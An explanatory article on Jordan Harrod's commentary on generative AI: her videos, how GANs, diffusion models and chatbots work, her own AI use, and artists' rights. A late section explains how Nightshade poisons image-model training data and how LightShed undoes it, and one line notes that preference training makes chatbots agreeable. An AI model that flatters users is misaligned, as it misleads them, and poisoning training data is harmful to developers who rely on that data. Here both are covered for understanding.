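# Jordan Harrod's coverage of generative AI, ChatGPT and AI art

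## Harrod's work before ChatGPT and how generative AI works

Jordan Harrod is an American biomedical researcher who has made YouTube videos about artificial intelligence (AI) for a general audience since 2018. Since 2022, much of her commentary has been about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from existing examples. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. By then Harrod had spent four years explaining less noticeable systems, such as the processing inside phone cameras and the software that monitors students during online exams, which is the subject of her most-viewed video.

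Harrod came to AI through medicine. She earned a degree in biomedical engineering from Cornell University in 2018. Before graduating, she spent a summer at Stanford University using machine learning to reconstruct MRI scans. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. She told MIT News for its profile *Jordan Harrod* (2021) that she knew nothing about the subject before that summer. She then joined the Harvard-MIT Program in Health Sciences and Technology, whose doctoral students do clinical rotations and take introductory courses alongside medical students. In 2021 she was studying how different parts of the brain govern arousal and consciousness, with the anesthesiologist Emery Brown and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden. Her later research examined the factors that lead to a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, some of which reflect the structure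 of the medical system, according to *Jordan Harrod*, an undated page on her former MIT laboratory's website. She has since finished the PhD, run a consulting practice and co-owned a streaming platform.

Harrod's medical background shaped the questions she asks about AI. In an interview recorded in March 2025 for AI6P's *AISW #056*, part of a newsletter and podcast series on how people use AI, she said that an AI ethics researcher at Cornell had introduced her to the field. She added that health care had made her think about a more basic ownership question than copyright, namely who owns data derived from a person's body.

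### The channel and the case for AI literacy

Harrod started the channel at the beginning of her doctorate, under the name everydAI. AI4K12's *EverydAI*, an entry in a catalogue of teaching resources, lists videos of five to ten minutes for viewers from middle school to adulthood. She told MIT News that she started it for fun because few people seemed to be discussing AI "in a casual way". The channel had 70,000 subscribers in August 2021 and about 85,600 in February 2025, so it grew much faster in its first three years than in the next three and a half, when AI became major news.

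In an undated email interview with NameOfUser57, published as *Jordan Harrod* on a YouTube fan wiki, Harrod said the hobby had turned into a second job. By then she had uploaded more than 130 videos. A video on a recent research paper took her a few hours, and a larger project took a few weeks. Her least favorite was an early video about AI and the computer game Dota 2, because she thought she had not understood the game well enough to discuss it, and the commenters had noticed.

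By 2021 she also wanted to correct exaggerated claims about technology. In the interview with MIT News, she complained about headlines that exaggerate a small study in mice to make mind-reading technology seem real, and said that viewers need reasonable expectations about what they will encounter in their own lives.

Harrod had already made a broader version of that case in her TEDxBeaconStreet talk, *AI Literacy, or Why Understanding AI Will Help You Every Day* (Harrod, 2019). According to its published summary, many people do not know where AI is regularly used or how it might affect them. Computer literacy let the public take part in society through modern technology, and the summary presents AI literacy as becoming necessary in the same way. AI literacy here means knowing enough about how AI systems work to judge when and how to use them. The comparison is imperfect because people mostly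 knew when they were using a computer, whereas an algorithm can rank a job application without the applicant knowing. AI literacy therefore has to begin with noticing that a system is there. When Harrod (2024) listed the talk on Contra, a site for freelancers, she described it as a talk about learning new AI tools and integrating them into business and personal life. This description is more practical than the 2019 summary and suits the consulting work she had taken up.

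### An artificial Tom Scott for $100

Her best-documented early project with generative AI dates from January 2021. Tom Scott, a British YouTuber with a very large audience, challenged her to make a deepfake of him on a budget of $100. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that depicts a real person doing or saying something they did not.

*Scientist Jordan Harrod Builds an "AI Tom Scott" Deepfake*, an article on the technology site Hackster, quotes Scott's explanation that he wanted "an automated digital puppet" to replace him completely. He ruled out the familiar method, in which an actor performs and software pastes another face over the actor's own. A puppet is harder to make because software has to supply the timing, gestures and voice that a face swap takes from a living performer. Hackster's writer found the result imperfect but "surprisingly convincing". Harrod discussed the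 dangers of deepfakes alongside the demonstration.

Part of the point was that almost anyone could afford a technique that costs $100. The price soon fell further. WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* describes how Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave an online platform a photograph of himself and got back a video of a lecture he had never delivered. The delivery was stiff and the mouth moved a little strangely, but a viewer who did not know Mollick well would probably not have noticed these flaws. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who tests how well people can tell real recordings from synthetic ones, told GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the current quality of such fakes "is the worst it will ever be".

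Hackster's writer attributed everything in the artificial Scott, from the text to the video, to generative adversarial networks. These networks were then a standard way to make realistic faces, so they could plausibly have produced the moving face. It is doubtful that they produced the text, because the leading text generators of 2021 were language models, which work on a different principle.

### Generative adversarial networks

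A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output such as a picture of a face. The discriminator takes a mix of real photographs and the generator's fakes, and estimates the probability that each is real. The two models train in alternation. The discriminator first adjusts its internal settings to tell real from fake more reliably, and then the generator adjusts its own in the direction that would have raised the discriminator's estimates for its fakes.

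In symbols, write D(x) for the probability that the discriminator gives a real picture x, and D(G(z)) for the probability it gives the fake that the generator makes from random numbers z. The discriminator tries to maximize the average of

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

and the generator tries to minimize it. Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.2. With natural logarithms the sum is about −0.33. If the generator improves until its fake earns 0.6, the sum drops to about −1.02. In the ideal end state the discriminator can do no better than a coin flip, answers 0.5 every time, and the sum settles at −1.39. The developer then usually discards the discriminator and keeps the generator.

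In the 2025 interview with AI6P, Harrod explained without notes how a GAN works, to illustrate why tools that detect AI-made content lag behind the tools that make it. In her account, one model generates content, starting "with white noise effectively", and an adversarial model checks it against the kind of output expected. The two go back and forth until the generated content fools the adversarial model.

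Harrod's description is accurate for a spoken summary. It includes the random starting point, the contest and the direction of progress. The second model, the discriminator, learns from many real examples what real pictures tend to be like, and it would accept a convincing face that matches none of them. Her phrase about expected output is the loosest part, because it could suggest that the discriminator checks each fake against a target picture. Her stopping rule also simplifies what happens in practice. Training can swing back and forth without settling, or the generator can produce little besides a handful of faces that fool the discriminator, a failure that engineers call mode collapse.

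### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Mode collapse and unstable training were among the reasons developers moved to diffusion, in which a single model learns to undo damage to images. The image generators at issue in the arguments over AI art make pictures from written descriptions. Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 all use diffusion to do this.

To train it, developers take a picture with a caption and add random noise, lightly in some cases and in others until almost nothing of the picture remains. The model receives the noisy version, the noise level and the caption, and has to estimate the noise. Because the developers added the noise themselves, they know the right answer and can correct the model after every attempt. For each pixel the mixture is

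noisy value = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (clean picture) down to 0 (pure noise). Take a pixel of brightness 0.8, a noise value of −0.4 and a = 0.25. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.054. A model that estimates the noise correctly can run the sum backwards and recover 0.8. One that guesses −0.3 recovers about 0.63, a visibly darker gray.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, with no original image underneath. The model still estimates the noise, guided by the user's description, and the program removes part of it. The slightly less random result goes back into the model, and after dozens of rounds a picture has formed. The rounds are necessary because countless pictures would fit the starting noise equally well, and removing all the noise at once would produce something like their blurred average. Small steps let the broad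 layout form before the detail.

The description guides each step. Many systems make two noise estimates per step, one with the description and one without, and exaggerate the difference to make the image follow the description more closely. Many also save computation by working on a compressed version of the image and expanding it at the end.

Some image generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of using diffusion. The first DALL-E and the image tool that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 both work this way.

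### How a language model picks its next word

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. It turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it, so "bank" is represented differently after "river" than after "savings". The model then scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

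A formula called softmax turns the model's scores for possible next words into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results. Before applying softmax, the model divides the scores by an adjustable setting called the temperature.

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
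| laptop | 3 | 66% | 87% | 47% |
| book | 2 | 24% | 12% | 29% |
| umbrella | 1 | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| volcano | −1 | 1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1 it would write "laptop" about two times in three. It adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Because the words are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers, and a high temperature makes the text more surprising and eventually produces an unlikely word such as "volcano".

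The scores come from training on huge amounts of text. The model is given a passage with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to each possible word. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true word, which would be 0.42 for "laptop" and 4.42 for "volcano". After each batch of examples, the training program shifts the model's settings slightly, so that the true words would have scored higher and the other words lower. GANs never did well at this task because a generator improves through tiny adjustments, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and there is no way to make "laptop" slightly more like "book".

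Grammar, facts and styles of argument all help with prediction, so the model learns a good deal of each. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicted the text, so a false statement that resembles true ones can get a high probability. The model can't look up whether a sentence is true unless a developer connects it to a search engine or another tool.

### From text predictor to chatbot

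After this training, a model continues the text it is given. If that text is the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well reply with four more geography questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it was trained on. Developers turn it into a chatbot with further training that relies on people's judgments.

First, people write good answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, and the model trains on these with the same next-word method as before. The model then produces several answers to one request, and people mark which they prefer. From many thousands of these choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number, called its reward. A common formula for the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' rewards. If the rewards are 2 and 1, people should prefer A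 about 73% of the time.

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model keeps the chatbot from producing odd text that gets a high score but that no human reader would like. The chatbot still picks one token at a time by weighted chance, but with different probabilities.

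Human feedback made ChatGPT usable by people who knew nothing about language models, but it also built the raters' tastes into the system. If raters prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hesitant, correct one, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on to ChatGPT. Developers have since added rewards from software that checks answers directly in mathematics and programming, but there is no such software for essays or advice.

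## ChatGPT, creators and classrooms, 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT gave Harrod a subject that her viewers could try for themselves. In *v0*, the August 2024 issue that launched her newsletter, she described her earlier output as weekly content that dissected the technical details of every new LLM update. Each video began with a question that led to more questions, and she ended up compressing several days of research, interviews with experts and more than 10,000 words of writing into about ten minutes. She once read case law on legal personhood for three hours, until two in the morning, to answer a question she would almost certainly cut.

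Two other videos covered public arguments about AI rather than new releases. In the March 2025 interview with AI6P, Harrod recalled a video of about 25 minutes on the controversy over political bias in AI, titled something like *Is AI too woke?* She was then still working on the other, *Should I Feel Guilty Using AI?*, about energy use.

In *Jordan Harrod on using AI to do the work you don’t want* (2023), an interview on Dropbox's blog, Harrod said that before 2012 most AI research took place at universities, which had no publicity campaigns. Companies then invested in the field, and by 2023 OpenAI was "announcing something every other week" and releasing systems that anyone could use. A channel that explains every announcement in effect lets those companies choose its topics.

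In early 2023 Harrod also spoke to the industry, giving a talk on the need for AI literacy at a conference held by Jasper, which sells AI writing software to marketing teams. *Gen AI Conference 2023* (Zenon, 2023) introduces a video interview with her recorded after the talk. The interview covered what worried and excited her about generative AI, how the industry might handle regulation that year, and what responsible use might soon look like.

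AI literacy had been Harrod's theme in 2019, but her audience's needs had changed. People at a generative AI conference already knew that AI existed and needed to judge what it was good for. Harrod still thought most people overlooked the older systems. In the Dropbox interview, she listed live captions on Zoom, social media recommendations and the software that links related topics in Google's search results. She said anyone with a smartphone probably interacts with AI every time they pick it up.

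### From exam proctors to ChatGPT in class

Harrod began covering AI in education before ChatGPT, with a video on whether automated proctors can detect cheating in online exams. Wayground's *Can AI Proctors Detect Online Exam Cheating?* is a seven-question quiz for university students, based on a video. It doesn't name the presenter, but its title and subject match Harrod's video. Judging by the answers that seem correct, the video explains that early services connected each student to a human proctor online, and that later ones added facial recognition to check who was taking the test. It also covers the difficulty of assembling unbiased examples to train a cheating detector, the risk that facial recognition will fail to identify students of color, and the strain of feeling constantly watched.

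KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that such software could not find one student's face, so she could not start a test. She moved closer to the screen, tried other parts of the room and stood on a table under the ceiling light. Shining a flashlight on her face finally worked. A teacher in the room could have checked her identification.

Detecting the cheating itself is harder, because software can only infer intent from behavior. The proctoring company ProctorU gave this as a reason for abandoning AI-only monitoring, in Times Higher Education's *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*. Software can recognize that a student is blowing their nose, but it can't tell whether they have an allergy or have hidden chemistry notes in the tissue. ProctorU had left instructors to review the recordings, but concluded that they lacked the time and training. It promised that its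 own staff would watch or review every session. The company had an interest in this conclusion because it was selling the human review, but it was also admitting the limits of a product it had sold.

These errors are worse because cheating is rare. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam and 20 of them cheat. Software that flags 90% of the cheaters and 5% of the honest students will flag 18 cheaters and 49 honest students, so nearly three in four of the flagged students are innocent. The same arithmetic applies to tools that try to detect essays written by ChatGPT, but instructors using those tools have no video to check.

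By 2023 teachers had to decide how to handle ChatGPT, which could write students' essays. On May 1, Harrod was a guest on a podcast from PocketLab, which makes sensors for school science lessons. The episode notes, PocketLab's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Your Classroom with Jordan Harrod* (2023), list as topics ChatGPT, how developers train AI, how accurate it is, and how it learns bias. Harrod and the host, Dave, also discussed how students could use AI in class, what they should avoid, and how teachers could use it to prepare students for the future.

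A student can check a chatbot's false date against a reference book, but a slant is harder to catch because every sentence in a slanted answer may be true. Harrod described one way to handle slant in the 2025 interview with AI6P. While researching, she had come across a study from an organization with a neutral-sounding name. She looked the organization up, judged it to be "center right at best", and read the study with that in mind. Because most training data is Western and in English, she suggested that users similarly ask how that affects what a chatbot tells them.

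### The human goal first

In the July 2023 interview with Dropbox, Harrod mentioned Parfait, a company that makes custom wigs for Black women and uses AI to match skin tone and improve the fit. Dropbox asked why a better wig interested her more than ChatGPT's latest features. She replied that she liked cases in which AI was not the obvious solution, where someone had a problem, could have tried many other things, and found that AI worked well. She thought people too often start with the "AI hammer" and invent problems for it to solve.

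She therefore advised businesses to decide what they want to achieve and then look for tools, which may or may not involve AI. "The human goal should come first," she said. Her example of the wrong approach was a company that hears GPT-6 (a hypothetical model at the time) has been released and tries to shoehorn it into its work. This was fairly pointed advice to give Dropbox's readers, since the company was promoting its own AI features beside the interview.

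Harrod's rule is a good defense against following fashion, but it works better for companies deciding what to adopt than for curious people deciding what to try. People often learn what a new tool can do by playing with it before they have a goal in mind. Harrod's own videos had included experiments with AI for cooking and mixing drinks, though she told Dropbox she did not expect AI to become a good cook any time soon.

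Dropbox also asked whether she was collaborating with AI or using it as a tool. "Using," she said, because people collaborate with people. She saw no functional difference between using the background remover in Canva, an online design program, and removing a background by hand in Photoshop. The comparison is less convincing for a chatbot, which can supply an argument its user had not thought of. But it rightly places responsibility on the user, as with a misleading picture made in Photoshop.

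### How she made a video in 2023

Harrod wanted AI to speed up the chores of production and to give her something to react to when she was stuck, especially while writing scripts. If she ran out of ideas, she usually asked Notion AI, the assistant built into her note-taking program, and sometimes ChatGPT. She explained that the result was often wrong, but rejecting it showed her what she did want to say, so she could start writing.

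This method makes use of a weakness of language models. A model trained to predict likely text tends to produce the expected version of a script, and a writer who can say what is wrong with that version has begun to work out her own. The writer needs enough knowledge and taste to reject the draft. A student new to the subject may have neither, and may keep the draft because it sounds finished.

The later stages of making a video were more mechanical. Harrod made her video thumbnails in Canva, using its tools for removing backgrounds and erasing objects. She edited some videos in Descript, which transcribes a recording and lets the user cut the video by deleting words from the transcript. Descript can also clone the speaker's voice and generate the intended words to replace a slip of the tongue. Harrod praised Opus, which uses GPT-4 to find the most attention-grabbing parts of a long video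 and turns them into short, captioned videos. She was also trying Reclaim, an AI scheduling program, and had not decided whether she liked it.

Harrod said she had not gone into YouTube to do these chores, and that handing them over left more time for new videos. She also hoped that AI would bring more people into creative work, such as someone who does not draw but wants to try graphic design, though she acknowledged the copyright problem in the data behind such tools.

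### Two accounts of a break

Harrod has described stepping back from this routine twice. The two accounts overlap, but they are about different things.

Harrod's August 2024 newsletter discusses what she published. About a year earlier, she had told subscribers that her content would take a new direction, but she knew only that it would not include another weekly dissection of LLM updates. She spent six months looking for an alternative, then remembered that her interest in AI came from an interest in "why people do the things they do" and what that reveals about the things they make. She called the gap in her output an accidental extended break.

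In her March 2025 AI6P interview about her use of AI, Harrod said that she had "essentially stopped using AI" for about six months in 2023. She disliked the content she was making and did not know whether the opinions she was expressing were her own. She wanted to find out which problems she actually had and what she thought, and then decide how to bring AI back into her work.

Harrod did not say that the two six-month periods were the same. The break from AI probably fell in the second half of 2023, because she was still describing several AI tools in the present tense in an interview that Dropbox published that July. The search for a new direction could have happened at the same time or continued into 2024. Her reasons for the two also differ. A creator can tire of covering product releases without doubting that her opinions are her own, and the doubt is more serious for someone whose work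 is explaining AI to other people. She did not say whether the tools had influenced her opinions or whether she had absorbed those opinions from the talk around her.

The newsletter that came out of the search, *es machina*, is about how people and AI systems affect each other. Its name is a play on *deus ex machina* ("god from the machine"), and Harrod intended it to mean "you are the machine". She planned three or four free issues a month, with room for research she had cut from videos and ideas she had never made into videos. She was still following LLMs, and the launch issue recommended the system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI's long report on that model's testing and risks, as an interesting read. The newsletter started on beehiiv and later moved to Substack, where Reletter's *es machina*, an undated directory entry, lists 12 issues, or three to four months' worth at the planned rate.

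### Dictation, Claude and a disclosure

By March 2025 Harrod was using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, almost every day and ChatGPT several times a week. She told AI6P that she chose tools by their ethics, by whether they solved a problem she really had, and by "vibes". She preferred Claude's vibes because she liked its tone and found ChatGPT's annoying. She found Gemini, Google's model, "a little bit wonky", and disclosed that she had early access to most versions of it through people she knew at Google DeepMind.

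Harrod uses this method to plan her week. She keeps a list of the main areas of her life and work, with current projects under each. She talks through the list into her phone for 15 or 20 minutes, because she thinks faster than she can write by hand. A saved prompt then tells the chatbot to sort what she said under the headings and set aside anything that doesn't fit. She copies the result into her notes by hand. An earlier version automated this with ChatGPT, but she dropped it because ChatGPT sorted the material badly.

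She also uses Claude to stop herself from second-guessing. She often has the right idea first, doubts it and then forgets it. When she remembers it while brainstorming a couple of weeks later, she asks Claude about it, and Claude responds that it is probably correct. This is weak evidence that the idea is right, since training on people's preferences rewards agreeable answers.

Harrod starts her newsletters with dictation as well. A program transcribes the recording, and Claude turns the transcript into a draft, following a long prompt that tells it to keep her voice. The draft usually misses what she wanted, so she writes her own version on a blank page with the draft open in another window. At the bottom of each newsletter, she tells readers how she used AI.

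The imperfect draft serves the same purpose as in 2023, but where Notion AI or ChatGPT used to supply ideas when she had none, Claude now rearranges ideas she has already spoken aloud. That is a real but incomplete safeguard for someone who was once unsure whose opinions she was publishing. The order and emphasis of a draft can change an argument even when every idea in it came from the writer. The disclosure identifies the tools she used but cannot show readers which sentences they shaped.

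She still edited her videos in Descript, and she avoided AI-generated images and video almost entirely.

### Consulting that removes tools

Harrod applies the same approach to other people's work as a consultant. Her portfolio on Contra includes a project on AI for small businesses and a technical review of generative AI in accounting. In her undated profile on Intro, a site that sells time with experts, she offers a 15-minute call for $27 and promises systems that "actually serve their goals (not the other way around)".

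Harrod told AI6P that people were puzzled to find a critic of AI helping companies to adopt it. She said she often tells clients to use much less. She proposed that one company with a staff of about eight cut its AI tools from 30 to six. She also described a friend's employer that had staff write a script for a presentation and upload it for a clone of their voice to read out. Harrod pointed out that they could just give the presentation, though in 2023 she had seen a use for voice cloning in repairing misspoken sentences.

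Harrod begins with the staff. Companies worry about "shadow AI", the AI that employees use without their managers' knowledge, because it creates legal and compliance risks. Harrod accepts that these risks exist, but she also treats shadow AI as evidence of what works, since employees have experimented and kept what helped them. She may interview 10 to 15 people before she writes guidelines and plans training. For individuals, she offers a three-month program based on her own six-month break.

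The accounts of Harrod's clients come from Harrod herself, and she gave figures only for the company with 30 tools. She does not always recommend less AI; in the same interview, she said that senior management has the lowest adoption in corporate settings and is probably one of the places that need it most. She also compromises on privacy in her own work. She tells clients about her automated notetaker, which she chose partly because, she said, it works on her own computer and does not send recordings to a remote server. But she often uploads the transcripts of client interviews to Claude or ChatGPT for analysis.

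### Writing aids and the charge of ableism

Harrod told AI6P that people who reject AI completely can get into "ableism territory" (prejudice or unfair treatment directed at disabled people) very quickly. She did not spell out the argument, but her own use of AI suggests it. She described AI as partly an assistive device that takes over tasks she finds hard. A program that organizes dictated notes helps people who have plenty to say but struggle to put it in order in writing, so a ban on all AI in writing burdens them far more than it burdens people who write easily.

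She considered some uses unacceptable, such as generating a whole newsletter with ChatGPT or exploiting another writer's work or voice. She asked critics to examine their first reaction before treating it as a moral judgment, and said she has to do the same. She worried more about people who refuse even to follow what is happening in AI, because they give up the knowledge they would need to change it.

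The interviewer, by contrast, had published a policy about a year earlier of not using AI for her writing, partly for ethical reasons and partly because "for me, writing is thinking" and she did not want to outsource her thinking. On this view, a writer finds out what she believes by trying sentences and seeing which ones fail, and she loses the chance to do that if a program supplies the sentences.

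The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the interviewer was describing a rule for herself and said it would be unfair to judge someone who uses AI to correct their grammar in a second language. They differ over where the thinking happens. Harrod does much of hers aloud, before Claude receives anything, and more when she rewrites the draft, so she may have outsourced little besides transcription and sorting. But sorting is part of thinking too, and in 2023 Harrod herself was unsure whose opinions she was expressing, which is a reason to take the interviewer's worry seriously.

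The charge of ableism is strongest against a ban on all writing aids. It is weaker against people who object to how companies obtained the text used to train those aids, because they could welcome the same aid if writers had agreed to the use of their work.

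## AI art, deepfakes and artists' rights

Harrod is stricter about using AI for images than for text. She drafts newsletters with Claude but almost never publishes an AI-made image, partly because of how developers obtained the art their models were trained on. She has explained this view in two interviews and a newsletter, and it grew more detailed as the issue came closer to her own work.

In July 2023, Harrod told Dropbox she hoped AI would open creative work to more people. She gave the copyright problem one sentence and proposed no remedy. She hoped people would use the new creative tools in a way that was fair to everyone, "which I think will be the hard part".

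By August 2024 the issue had reached YouTube. Harrod's newsletter linked to a report on a YouTuber's class action against OpenAI for scraping transcripts of creators' videos. It also linked to a Proof News investigation that found Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had trained models on a dataset of subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. Subtitles give developers of large language models a huge supply of spoken explanations, like those in Harrod's own videos. She wrote that she had become very interested in ways to prevent scraping and in royalty-like licensing systems. She also linked to a Wired article about ProRata, a startup that planned to estimate how much each source contributed to a chatbot's answer and share the revenue accordingly.

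### Opt-in images and "shiny" video

Harrod explained her position most fully in the interview with AI6P, recorded on March 17, 2025. She said that if she used AI-made pictures at all, they would come from Adobe Firefly or another platform whose contributors had opted in and received some payment. She did not think it was right for her personally to make an AI video out of other people's art.

Her other reason was that AI video looked bad to her. She found it shiny in a way she could not quite explain, with a touch of the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. She said she would rather pay for good footage even if she had no moral objection to it.

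That judgment dates from early 2025. Two months later, Google released Veo 3, which generated video with speech and sound. In the fall, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for short AI videos. The YouTuber Casey Neistat called it a "TikTok clone where every video is AI". Fortune (2025) reported that it was becoming hard to tell what was real, and that Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast) feared for the millions of people who make videos for a living. In a 2026 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the science photographer Felice Frankel played news clips about AI-made footage that people online had struggled to identify.

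AVNetwork's *NAB Show 2026* (2026), a report from the American broadcasters' trade fair, reports that some in the industry think AI content still looks and feels different from human work. One speaker compared a favorite creator to "a friend I've never met". A viewer who feels that way may reject even a flawless fake. But although Harrod's complaint about shininess gets weaker with each new model, her moral objection becomes more pressing, because a convincing video competes more directly with the artists whose work went into it.

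### Did Adobe Firefly's contributors consent?

When Adobe launched Firefly in 2023, it promised to train only on work by artists who had given permission, according to Creative Bloq's *The best AI art tutorials*. Harrod's interviewer had two objections.

She recalled that 5% to 10% of Firefly's training images had come from Midjourney, a rival generator whose makers had not asked artists for permission. This is broadly correct. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the training images were AI-made, including some from Midjourney. People had sold them through Adobe Stock, the picture library that Adobe used to train Firefly. Firefly was therefore trained indirectly on some of the art that Adobe had promised to avoid.

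The interviewer had also spoken to a technical artist and longtime Adobe customer who said that the company had used his work without consent or payment, that clients were now generating images instead of hiring him, and that his business of more than twenty years had collapsed. Adobe says it trained on Adobe Stock, openly licensed pictures and works out of copyright, not on customers' private files, and one secondhand account isn't enough to disprove that.

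People who sold pictures through Adobe Stock have a better-documented grievance. To train Firefly, Adobe relied on the general license they had accepted when they uploaded their work, often years before Firefly existed. It did not ask them again or let them exclude pictures from the training data while keeping them in the library. It began paying them a bonus in September 2023, months after the first version of Firefly appeared. Harrod's description of Firefly is therefore too generous, because contributors received money but never opted in.

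Canva comes closer to her standard. She was unsure whether it paid contributors for AI use on top of their ordinary stock fees. In October 2023 the company had announced a three-year, $200 million fund that would include payments to contributors who allowed AI training on their work.

When she heard the objections to Adobe, Harrod replied that the most ethical option available is often still not very ethical, and that people should keep pressuring companies.

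### Can anyone trace a picture to its sources?

The interviewer asked Harrod about the Cultural Intellectual Property Rights Initiative's "3Cs' Rule", which says that anyone who uses creative work should get the maker's consent, give them credit and pay them compensation. Harrod supported the rule and thought it would be easy to write into law, but she could not see how to get such a law passed.

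She also had a technical doubt about how to decide which artists to pay when OpenAI's DALL-E makes a picture. A request for the style of Degas offers a clue, she said, but otherwise no training image accounts for a particular pixel.

She is right about the pixels. Each training picture nudges the same shared settings inside the model, and the nudges from millions of pictures pile up. But it may still be possible to estimate how much a picture contributed. Researchers who work on this problem, called data attribution, ask what would have happened if the developer had left the picture out:

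influence of a picture = error without it − error with it

The error measures how poorly the model reconstructs the generated image from a copy with noise added. If the error is 0.30 for a model trained without a certain seascape and 0.25 for one trained with it, the seascape has an influence of 0.05. Calculating every picture's influence exactly would require retraining the model once per picture, so researchers look for shortcuts.

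In 2023, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues found a way to test the shortcuts. They gave an existing model extra training on a chosen picture or small set of pictures, used the model to generate new images, and checked whether each shortcut could find the chosen pictures in a large pool. In 2024 they proposed a new method, which makes a model "unlearn" a generated image and then looks for the training pictures that the model has also become worse at reconstructing. When they retrained a model without those pictures, it lost much of its ability to make the image. They did this with a dataset of roughly 100,000 pictures, whereas commercial generators learn from hundreds of millions or billions.

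Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that the image generator Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly. They found about a hundred such copies after searching among 350,000 pictures that appeared many times in the training data, so such copies are rare.

Even perfect measurements of each artist's influence wouldn't settle how much to pay them. Suppose that two artists paint similar seascapes. A company can sell a new seascape for $10 if its generator was trained on one artist's work, for $12 if it was trained on both, and for nothing if it was trained on neither. Removing one artist's work from the full set lowers the price by only $2, so paying each artist by influence leaves $8 with the company. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each artist's work adds when it is included first ($10) and second ($2). Each artist gets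 $6, and the whole $12 goes to the artists. The rule is attractive, but choosing it is a decision about fairness.

### Paying artists without tracing

Artists can be paid without waiting for any of this. Music collecting societies charge each radio station one fee for a whole catalogue and divide the money among songwriters according to how often stations play their songs. Shutterstock, another picture library, set up a fund in 2022 that pays contributors according to how much of their work is in the datasets it licenses to AI developers, which only requires counting what went into them.

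Paying artists by the number of their pictures in a dataset is crude, because a picture that shaped thousands of outputs earns the same as one that shaped almost none. The payments can also be tiny. An artist with 200 pictures in a dataset of 100 million would get $20 from a pool of $10 million. In the same interview, Harrod said that the United States undervalues and underfunds the arts, so artists have little bargaining power. That explains the small payments better than the tracing problem does.

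Some authors have received much more. In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) reports that a court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in July 2026. That is about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, before legal fees, and payment did not require tracing Claude's sentences to particular books. Mills treats the figure as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. This is misleading because Anthropic was settling claims that it had downloaded pirated copies, and the judge had already accepted the training itself as fair use.

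A developer can get artists' consent without any tracing, by asking before training begins. Cartoon Brew's *Artists Share AI Experiences And Anxieties In New Video Essay* lists the legal minimum that the YouTuber Martin Perhiniak proposed for image generators, with consent near the top. He would require fully transparent datasets and royalties for artists who opt in, and would ban exact imitation of an artist's style. Credit is harder, because a developer could publish a list of everyone whose work it used, but naming the artists behind a particular picture would bring back the attribution problem.

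### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists who can't rely on permission or payment can try to make their pictures useless for training. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two free programs for this. Glaze disguises an artist's style, and Nightshade is designed to make a model learn something false, such as that a dog looks like a cat.

Both programs exploit the difference between what a person sees and what a model measures. Write F(x) for the list of numbers by which a model represents a picture x, and t for a decoy, such as a picture of a cat. The program looks for a small change d that brings

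F(x + d) close to F(t)

while keeping d too faint for people to notice. A model that trains on the altered dog, with the caption "dog", then learns to connect the word with the features of a cat.

Harrod told AI6P that she is usually delighted at first by a tool like Nightshade, but then has to ask how many people use it compared with all the training data and the wider artistic community. People who follow AI closely can mistake their own circle's opinions for everyone's. The size and age of the training data support her caution. LAION-5B, which was used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, linked to more than five billion captioned pictures, and its makers had gathered them all before Nightshade existed.

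Nightshade attacks one concept at a time, so its poisoned images should be compared with the training images of that concept rather than with the whole dataset. Even a common concept appears in only a small fraction of training images, and the Chicago researchers reported that fewer than 100 poisoned samples could corrupt a prompt in one version of Stable Diffusion. Glaze can also help a single artist even if no one else uses it, provided that few unprotected copies of that artist's work are online.

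The more serious weakness is the arms race the interviewer described, in which developers learn to undo the poisoning and artists need a better poison. In 2025 another group of researchers presented LightShed, which detects the hidden changes and removes most of their effect. An artist can't update a picture that someone has already downloaded, so developers have the advantage if they later find a way to undo its poisoning.

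### Leaks, fakes and Harrod's own likeness

The AI-made pictures in Adobe Stock were part of a wider problem of AI-made material getting into stock libraries. Harrod had heard of creators who paid for stock footage because they wanted human work, used a clip, and then faced viewers angry that they had used AI. The clip was AI-made, and the library had not known. Harrod called this a failure of due diligence.

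She had some sympathy for the libraries, because detectors lag behind the newest generators. She also thought many companies could try much harder. Both points are fair. A program that checks only the finished picture will tend to lag, but a library can also ask for the original camera files or look into an account that uploads 5,000 landscapes in a week.

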